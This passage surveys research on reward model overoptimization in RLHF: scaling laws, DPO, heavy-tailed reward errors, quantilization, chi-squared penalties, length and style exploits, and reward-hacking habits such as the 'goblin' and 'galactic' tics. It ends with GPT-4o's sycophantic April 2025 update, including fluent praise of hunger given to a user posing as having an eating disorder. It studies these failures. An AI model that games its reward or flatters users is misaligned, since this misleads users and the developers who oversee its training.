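*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the quality of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that has moved K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), which gives the square-root trend again. The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt. If a fraction p of the 2M responses suit it,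 the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Moving further than about log(pM) nats is then pointless or harmful, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of additional KL.

They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew with √(log M), as predicted, both under best-of-n sampling and when they reweighted the samples by the exponential formula for the optimal penalized policy. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. They did not train a policy or use human preferences, and with 8,192 samples per prompt they reached only about 8 nats of KL divergence.

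### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model at each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

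R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining over k stages thus adds b d log k to the gold score. With the invented coefficients above and d = 7.39, four stages would raise it from 1.48 to 3.53. The formula must fail for large k, because it implies unlimited improvement as the stages get smaller.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, most when each new reward model trained on the comparisons from every round so far. For most methods, the gains tapered off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant. This pattern doesn't contradict the predicted logarithmic trend, which also flattens quickly.

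The formula assumes that each stage continues from where the last one ended, but Wolf and colleagues found that policies trained this way often failed to recover from early overoptimization. A new reward model corrects the score but doesn't necessarily undo behavior the policy learned from the old one. Restarting each round from the supervised model was more robust, though it limited how far a policy could improve.

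### The limits of a gold model

The simulation measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. One of Gao and colleagues' sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a rambling description of a pothole, which scored 0.55 and so counts as the better answer in the experiment.

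This kind of measurement would have missed the 2019 summarizer's copying, since the fault was in what the labelers rewarded. Proxy and gold models built from similar language models may also share errors, and an exploit that gets a high score from both counts as an improvement. Real overoptimization could therefore start earlier than the curves suggest.

Gao and colleagues also urge caution in extrapolating from the trends they measured. Their policies found the proxy's errors through trial and error and were too weak to manipulate it deliberately. Gao and colleagues expect that more capable systems might do so, which could break the trends.

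### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some methods do away with the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the optimal penalized policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences in reward, so the term with Z cancels. This leaves a loss on the policy itself that includes the reference policy and β, and developers can minimize it directly on a set of comparisons.

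Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on the same Reddit summarization task. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At low values of β, which constrain the divergence only loosely, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models deteriorated almost at once, while the largest models trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

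Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well when win rate replaced gold score, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. So the rise and fall is better established than the formula's logarithmic term.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest the cause is that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. The policy can't be searching for high scores from a faulty reward model, because these methods use no separate reward model and train on a fixed set of responses. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that always gives the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial environment,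 all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from their data.

DPO computes the log-ratios only for responses in the dataset, so probability can shift to other responses without the loss directly penalizing it. PPO samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to those responses as soon as they are sampled.

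## What a KL limit permits when reward errors have heavy tails

KL divergence is an average over a policy's responses, so a policy can make a few absurd responses vastly more common while hardly changing its KL divergence, provided they remain a small share of its output. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the reward model's error. They show that whether this matters depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare.

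### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution, written F̄(t), is the probability of a value above t. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(at) F̄(t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a. All other distributions, including the normal and the exponential, are light-tailed.

If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), errors above 20 are about 22,000 times rarer than errors above 10. If the chance is 1/t², they are only four times rarer.

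Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit cannot cap a policy's average score when the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite average. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The proof does not require the error to be independent of the true value. If the true value is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's level as the KL divergence approaches zero, so in that limit the whole gain in score is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

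The result for light tails is much more encouraging, but it needs stronger assumptions. X and V must be independent and light-tailed, V must have no upper limit, and U must have a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the true value of the optimal penalized policy rises without limit as β approaches zero.

The difference comes from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every value of V, so V rises exactly as it would under a perfect reward model. This requires exp(X/β) to have a finite average. Normally distributed errors meet that condition at every β, and exponentially distributed errors fail it once β is small. Heavy-tailed errors fail it at every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

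### A sliver of probability

The proof for heavy tails constructs a policy that raises the average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence. The policy raises the total probability of all responses scoring above a high threshold t to c/t and scales down the rest slightly to make room. These responses add at least about (c/t) × t = c points to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/F̄(t)), where F̄(t) is the original probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so raising the threshold drives the KL divergence to zero while the gain stays at about c or more. With the tail e^(−t), log(1/F̄(t)) is exactly t, and the KL divergence approaches c nats instead.

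For a numerical example, let the chance of an error above t be 1/t² for t of at least 1. Only one response in a trillion then has an error above one million. Raising the probability of these responses to 0.001 gives

KL = 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197 nats.

With this tail, errors above t average 2t, so the change adds about 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000 points. Higher thresholds produce the same gain with less KL divergence:

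| Errors above | Probability in the reference policy | Probability in the new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.02 | 2,000 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 2,000 |

Under the exponential tail e^(−t), errors above 27.6 have a one-in-a-trillion probability and average 28.6. Raising that probability to 0.001 gives the same KL divergence but adds only about 0.03 points.

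A larger β does not solve the problem, because even at β = 10,000 the penalty for the middle row is about 200 points, a tenth of the gain. Reading samples would not help much, because 999 responses in 1,000 come from the reference policy's ordinary output. The average user would find the model about as good as before training, so "catastrophic" refers more to the failure of the training than to the typical response.

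### Searching reward models for extreme scores

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 short texts that Llama 7B-chat had written. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The team gave more weight to the results on Llama's texts because RLHF starts from a language model, not random tokens.

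Sampling can't reach responses as rare as one in a trillion, so the team also ran Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a search method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a score. After 1,000 rounds on texts of 133 tokens, the best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Llama's log-probability for that text was about −1,340, or roughly −10 per token. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by 0.019 (the paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its other figures). With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead keep only the best of every 630,000 ordinary responses, which would raise the average score far more.

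These scores are consistent with light-tailed error, which may explain why a policy under a KL penalty had little to gain from gibberish with these reward models. But the evidence is thin, because the search took about eight hours on one GPU and covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, since extreme errors could cancel extreme true values, although Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

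The finding is even weaker evidence about future rewards. Both models score text, but developers may also reward a system for what it achieves in the world. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded for profit, and financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

### Light tails are not enough

If the errors of reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the drop in real quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute it mainly to dependence between error and true value, although they can't exclude heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models. This explanation also fits Gao and colleagues' account, in which a proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from familiar text.

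An example from Kwa and colleagues shows that a little dependence between error and true quality can limit the gains from selection, even when the score has light tails. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and zero for all others. The score is then unbiased at every level of quality. Yet almost all the highest scores belong to middling responses with large errors, so selecting ever higher scores never raises average quality more than one standard deviation above the mean.

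Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain the success of RLHF, and a rough calculation supports them. If true value is normally distributed under the reference policy, the √(2K) limit from the previous section holds whether or not the errors are independent. At 10 nats, it allows average true value to shift by 4.5 standard deviations in either direction. A KL limit therefore restricts the damage when tails are light, but it still allows a policy far worse than the ones people have trained at that divergence.

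### Objections to the theorem

A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues reply that the theorem still matters if scores can become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range. The objection still suggests a remedy, which is to impose a low maximum by clipping rewards. If no error can exceed 100 points, raising the total probability of a small set of responses to 0.001 adds at most about 0.1 points to the average error. Kwa and colleagues agree that bounded rewards prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But clipping creates its own error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one, which gives it no reason to treat them differently.

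Training may also never find the bad policy. In the numerical example, 2 million samples from the reference policy would have about one chance in 500,000 of including a single response with an error above one million. If training did find such a response, its score should stand out in the logs. Kwa and colleagues concede that the outcome depends on training dynamics and that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could leave room for real improvement.

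They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller did. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model and how severe each exploit is. With KL fixed, a policy that makes its exploits more severe must either exploit less often or lower its quality. Once exploits supply most of the score, lowering quality loses less reward than exploiting less often, so they expect quality to fall back to about where it started. They have not tested this prediction by training a policy.

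True value may also have a heavy tail. The theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, so a tiny KL divergence would then permit unlimited average gains in true value, or unlimited average harm if rare responses can do extreme harm. Kwa and colleagues get a clearer answer by modeling optimization differently, as a random choice among responses whose scores exceed a threshold. If error and true value are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true value returns to its level without selection as the threshold rises. This suggests that the problem isn't specific to KL divergence. The result doesn't apply when the two tails are similar or when error and value are dependent.

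### Capping the probability ratio

The sliver policy works because a KL limit allows it to make some responses a billion times as likely as before. Quantilization prevents this directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016) as an alternative to maximizing a flawed goal. Her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

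A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's responses by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it samples from the best 1%. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, which also limits harm. If h(y) is the harm from response y and is never negative, then

Σ π(y) h(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ ρ(y) h(y).

Average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's, even if harm is heavy-tailed and the score reflects it badly. In the earlier example, a 1% quantilizer could raise the probability of the million-point errors from 10⁻¹² to at most 10⁻¹⁰. Its KL divergence from the reference is 4.6 nats, over 200 times the sliver policy's, even though its guarantee is stronger. Best-of-n sampling gives the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q.

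The cap has to apply to whole responses, because allowing each token to become 10% more likely would let a 100-token response become nearly 14,000 times as likely. The guarantee also depends on the reference policy being reasonably safe, and a later section covers a failure caused by anchoring to a model that imitates people.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. He trained quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, rather than using a language model as the reference. In all three tasks, they did better on the true goal than systems that maximized the proxy. The pinball maximizer, for example, trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two tasks and clearly better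 only in the third, which involved making a simulated robot hop forward, with q = 0.01.

Carey also shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the value the proxy leaves out. Without that limit, rare large benefits could offset frequent harms in the demonstrations' average, and a quantilizer might reproduce the harms without the benefits.

### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared divergence replaces the hard cap with a penalty that grows much faster than KL. It is

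χ²(π‖ρ) = the average of π(y)/ρ(y) − 1 over responses y drawn from π,

whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Making a behavior universal when the reference policy shows it in a fraction p of responses takes a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1. That is 9 for a one-in-ten behavior and about a trillion for a one-in-a-trillion behavior, where the KL divergences are 2.3 and 27.6. The sliver policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about one million.

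Chi-squared divergence limits the shift in any quantity f(y) with finite variance under the reference policy. Its average changes by

Σ ρ(y) × ( π(y)/ρ(y) − 1 ) × ( f(y) − f̄ ),

where f̄ is its average under ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of f. Errors with the tail 1/t³ have a standard deviation of 0.87, so a chi-squared divergence of 1 lets their average rise by at most 0.87, while any KL limit lets it rise without bound. The tail 1/t² is just heavy enough to have infinite variance, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

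Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this limit into a guarantee about true reward. Suppose proxy and true reward have a correlation r under the reference policy. Measure improvements in standard deviations, and write them Δproxy and Δtrue. Then

Δtrue ≥ ( Δproxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ) / r.

If the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the reference policy is 0.8, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 from the reference that raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations must raise true reward by at least 0.25 standard deviations. This guarantee does not require error and true value to be independent, but it becomes uninformative as the policy moves away from the reference. A KL divergence of K nats implies a chi-squared divergence of at least e^K − 1, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats. At that divergence, the bound subtracts at least 89 standard deviations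 from the proxy gain, far more than any plausible gain. Calculating the bound also requires r, which developers seldom know.

### Experiments with stronger penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared penalties in RLHF, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the true reward, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the trained policy scored 16.81 under KL and 16.94 under chi-squared. Both prevented the collapse, and the difference between them was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Chi-squared performed well over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more in practice because developers can't tune the coefficient against the true reward.

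For systems that act over many steps, the team found that what the penalty compared mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward partly favored saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's individual actions, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the situations the policy reached improved considerably on the reference policy with either divergence, while penalizing differences in actions did not improve on it. A chatbot that gives a single response has no later situations to reach, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent in the team's RLHF test.

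*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies a chi-squared penalty to DPO, which trains directly on comparisons. The resulting variant, χPO, replaces log(π/ρ) in the loss with π/ρ + log(π/ρ), which corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL divergence together. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most roughly 1 + R/β, whereas KL alone allows a factor of roughly exp(R/β).

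In the opening section's worked example, gibberish took over 99.85% of responses at β = 0.25. With the combined penalty at the same β, gibberish stays at about 3 in 100 billion, but flattery, which was common from the start, reaches 33%. At β = 0.1, gibberish is still below one in ten billion, but flattery reaches 72%.

Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter summarizer on the Reddit task and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline.

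| β | Epochs | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results are almost identical, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF test, but χPO has an advantage when training runs too long or β is too small. Part of that advantage comes from χPO keeping the policy closer to the reference at the same β. χPO still overoptimizes, falling to 48.0% after four epochs at the larger β.

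Later theory extends the guarantee to the Rényi divergences, a related family in which one member equals log(1 + χ²). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence of order above 1 rules out unlimited reward inflation when rewards have sub-Weibull tails. These tails can be heavier than exponential but must shrink faster than any inverse power of t, so this result doesn't cover the 1/t² tail either.

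*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward model instead of the penalty, training it to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. The paper compares PPO with and without KL regularization. The KL penalty made the policy much better with an ordinary reward model but worse with the pessimistic one.

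## Longer answers and favored formatting

Chi-squared penalties limit responses that were rare under the reference policy, but they do little about habits the policy already has. Length is the most common example. A language model ends an answer by producing a special end token. Suppose the reference policy produces this token with probability 1% at every step, so that its answers average 100 tokens. Halving that probability and changing nothing else doubles the average length, with a KL divergence of about 0.0015 nats per token, or 0.3 nats for a 200-token answer. Formatting can change with nearly as little divergence. If one reference answer in five contains a bulleted list, putting a list in every answer gives a KL divergence of 1.6 nats.

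### How much of the reward is length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from length. The study trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human judgments of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, labeled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of synthetic dialogue replies, in which a model wrote the worse reply after being instructed, for example, to be unhelpful.

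Answers grew longer after PPO in all three settings. To isolate the effect of length, the team sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared average scores before and after training within each band. Any overall gain not explained by gains within bands came from answers moving to longer bands. The team also repeated the runs with the KL coefficient β raised from 0.04 to 0.12. They went no higher because larger values kept training from converging.

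| | Tokens before PPO | Tokens, β = 0.04 | Tokens, β = 0.12 | Reward gain due to length, β = 0.04 | Reward gain due to length, β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 98% | 85% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 47% | 44% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 73% | 81% |

The 98% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few of the trained WebGPT answers were as short as the original ones. Answer lengths overlapped more in the run with the stronger penalty, and length still accounted for 85% of its gain. Length probably accounted for less of the gain on Stack because answers there were already close to a length limit before training.

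Tripling β cut the extra length sharply on WebGPT but hardly at all elsewhere. It also lowered the reward in every setting, and the resulting policies won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with the standard ones. Length still accounted for a similar share of the remaining gain. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' sweep, in which a stronger penalty reduced how far the policy moved but didn't change the direction.

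One of Singhal and colleagues' baselines shows why the KL penalty did so little to limit length. They drew eight answers from the model before PPO and kept the longest. By the best-of-n formula, this produces a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats from the original model, yet on RLCD it doubled the average length to 117 tokens, more than PPO reached. At β = 0.04, the penalty for 1.2 nats is 0.05 points of reward, while PPO raised the average RLCD score by 0.94 points.

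### Rewarding nothing but length

The team then replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. The target L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of LLM judges, built to simulate human preferences, compared each method's answers with the untrained model's.

| Win rate against the untrained model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
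|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same, without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A policy trained with a reward formula that scored only answer length did as well as one trained with a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of preferences. The judges' preference for longer answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than the formula-trained policy's answers but won only about half of its comparisons.

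The improvement seems to have depended on the KL penalty. Without it, the formula produced longer answers on those two datasets, and the judges liked them less. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy reached its target by adding description. They did not test this, and Gwern's looping tunes show that repetition can incur little KL penalty. Still, this is one of the clearer cases of a KL penalty helping a crude reward produce a modest improvement.

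The preference labels favored longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched them 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The reward models had learned little from most comparisons, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. A reward model for harmlessness did not score longer answers higher, and PPO against it did not lengthen answers, so reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen them by itself. DPO lengthened answers on all three datasets.

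Balancing the comparisons by length worked well on Stack, where answers fell to 148 tokens and beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length barely changed.

### Removing length from the reward

*ODIN* (2024), by a team at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, separates length from quality inside the reward model. The model produces two scores, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and training fits their sum to human comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An added loss,

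|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length),

pushes the quality score toward zero correlation with length and the length score toward perfect correlation. A further term keeps the weights behind the two scores orthogonal. Reinforcement learning then uses r_Q and discards r_L.

The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight student raters compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths and preferred those trained with the new reward. The team also tried simply raising β, which prevented excessive length but pulled the policy back toward its starting point and lowered its win score.

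The repair was less complete than the correlation suggests. When people had preferred the shorter of two answers, the ordinary reward model agreed with them 39% of the time and the repaired one 45%, still below chance. When they had preferred the longer, the ordinary model agreed 87% of the time and the repaired one 82%. This is probably because the added loss measures correlation across answers to different prompts, which can be near zero while the model still favors the longer of two answers to the same prompt. The team left other surface features to future work, so *ODIN* can't show whether the model came to rely on one of them instead of length.

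### Correcting a public ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. Visitors read two anonymous answers to their own prompt and choose the better one, and a Bradley–Terry regression turns the votes into a strength for each model. The correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds the style differences between the answers to that regression, so that the probability that model A wins becomes

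σ( strength_A − strength_B + γ · style difference ).

The regression measures the difference in length between two answers as (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), rescaled, and treats headers, bold text and lists the same way. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between equally strong models, an answer that is longer by one unit of the rescaled difference has a 56% chance of winning. When the regression left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of formatting was therefore due to length.

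With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. GPT-4o-mini had advantages besides style. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* noted its lists and line breaks but also pointed to Claude's frequent refusals. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Longer answers may also be better, in which case the controls discount some real quality along with the padding.

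By 2025, models on Arena had become more emotional. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added emoji counts and tone, graded by a language model, to the controls. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. In Arena's data, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive tone still helped when the regression ignored formatting. Voters may have favored cheerfulness all along, so these results don't prove that tone replaced length. A correction covers only the features someone has thought to list, and it changes only the ranking. A developer who trains on the raw votes still rewards length and cheerfulness.

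### Habits that spread in 2026

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found exploits of this kind in much newer models. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counseling clients and writing short stories. The counseling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' annotations, and the story reward model on people's preferences between stories. Both rewards kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell.

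The remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for bad habits that raise the reward model's scores, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every response against the list of active penalties, and each match subtracts half a point from the reward.

| Benchmark score | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
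|---|---|---|
| Counseling (1 to 6), reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (0 to 100), reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In counseling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60% when only the reward model guided training. Replies also restated the client's words at length, asked several questions at once and listed options to choose from. One client, asked whether they had managed to pause before their irritation boiled over, answered "Kinda took over." The policy responded with a long recap, a bulleted list of exercises and two questions.

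Almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Stories also ran past 2,000 words with one epilogue after another. By step 10, the penalty writer had flagged circular, pseudo-profound dialogue, in which characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or mean nothing. At step 15, it flagged degenerate text, with stray foreign characters and broken words inside English sentences.

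By the end of training on the reward model alone, over 90% of counseling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits on the final list, with an average of more than four per reply. The penalties brought the average below two. They reduced the most common habits but didn't eliminate them, and they worked only after a person or, in this case, a language model had noticed the problem. For example, "Okay" spread just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty targeted it.

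Baldo and colleagues also tried repairing the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons that favored high-scoring replies without the habits over replies with them, then trained a new policy. Its benchmark score again rose and fell, and most of its habits were new. Several of the old penalties had targeted padding, but the new habits included replies that were too short, such as a one-word "Night." to end a conversation. Here one surface feature did replace another, although stacked questions also returned.

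The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of keeping a policy close to its starting point. The training loss included a KL regularizer borrowed from another model, Kimi K2.5, but the paper doesn't specify whether the regularizer did this, and the team didn't vary it.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a similar habit in ChatGPT. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets it audited, this reward favored answers that mentioned the creatures over answers to the same problem that didn't. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

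The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI describes a loop in which developers reuse a model's rewarded outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to produce them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which used the word more than its predecessor despite never having a Nerdy mode.

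OpenAI doesn't discuss KL penalties, but such a loop would weaken their effect. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, so the penalty does less to discourage a habit that was in the fine-tuning data. If the share of the reference policy's answers that mention goblins rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the KL divergence needed to mention them in every answer falls from 6.9 nats to 3.9.

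### Taste or exploitation

A goblin in an answer does no harm, and OpenAI says a single one could be charming. Longer answers can also be useful. In Singhal and colleagues' study, the starting model was asked which mixture a magnet could separate, and it chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminum nails, then explained in several sentences why a magnet wouldn't work on the other mixtures. If people like fuller answers and a warmer tone, a model that provides them is partly doing its job.

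That defense is weaker for a habit that appears whatever the prompt. A reader might enjoy one galactic story, but a reward model that scores each story separately can't detect that all the others are galactic too. In the counseling runs, ratings for natural, unformulaic language fell most sharply, and three LLM judges agreed that overall quality fell. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, so their ratings are imperfect evidence. But these judges lowered their ratings while the policy's reward was still rising, which is hard to explain if the reward was simply tracking good taste.

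The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* treats the obsession as a sign of a deeper problem in AI training. The way the KL penalty is calculated supports that reading, because a harmful habit such as flattery takes no more KL divergence to spread than a harmless one that was equally common to begin with.

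## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it agree with users and praise them far too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that a claim, plan or piece of work doesn't merit. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

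### Release and rollback

OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By April 27 its staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On April 28 they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's post of April 29, attributed the problem to the company's focus on short-term feedback.

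*The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT replied with polished aphorisms praising hunger. Because the flattery was fluent, a check for gibberish would not have stopped that reply.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

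Results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a live comparison, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

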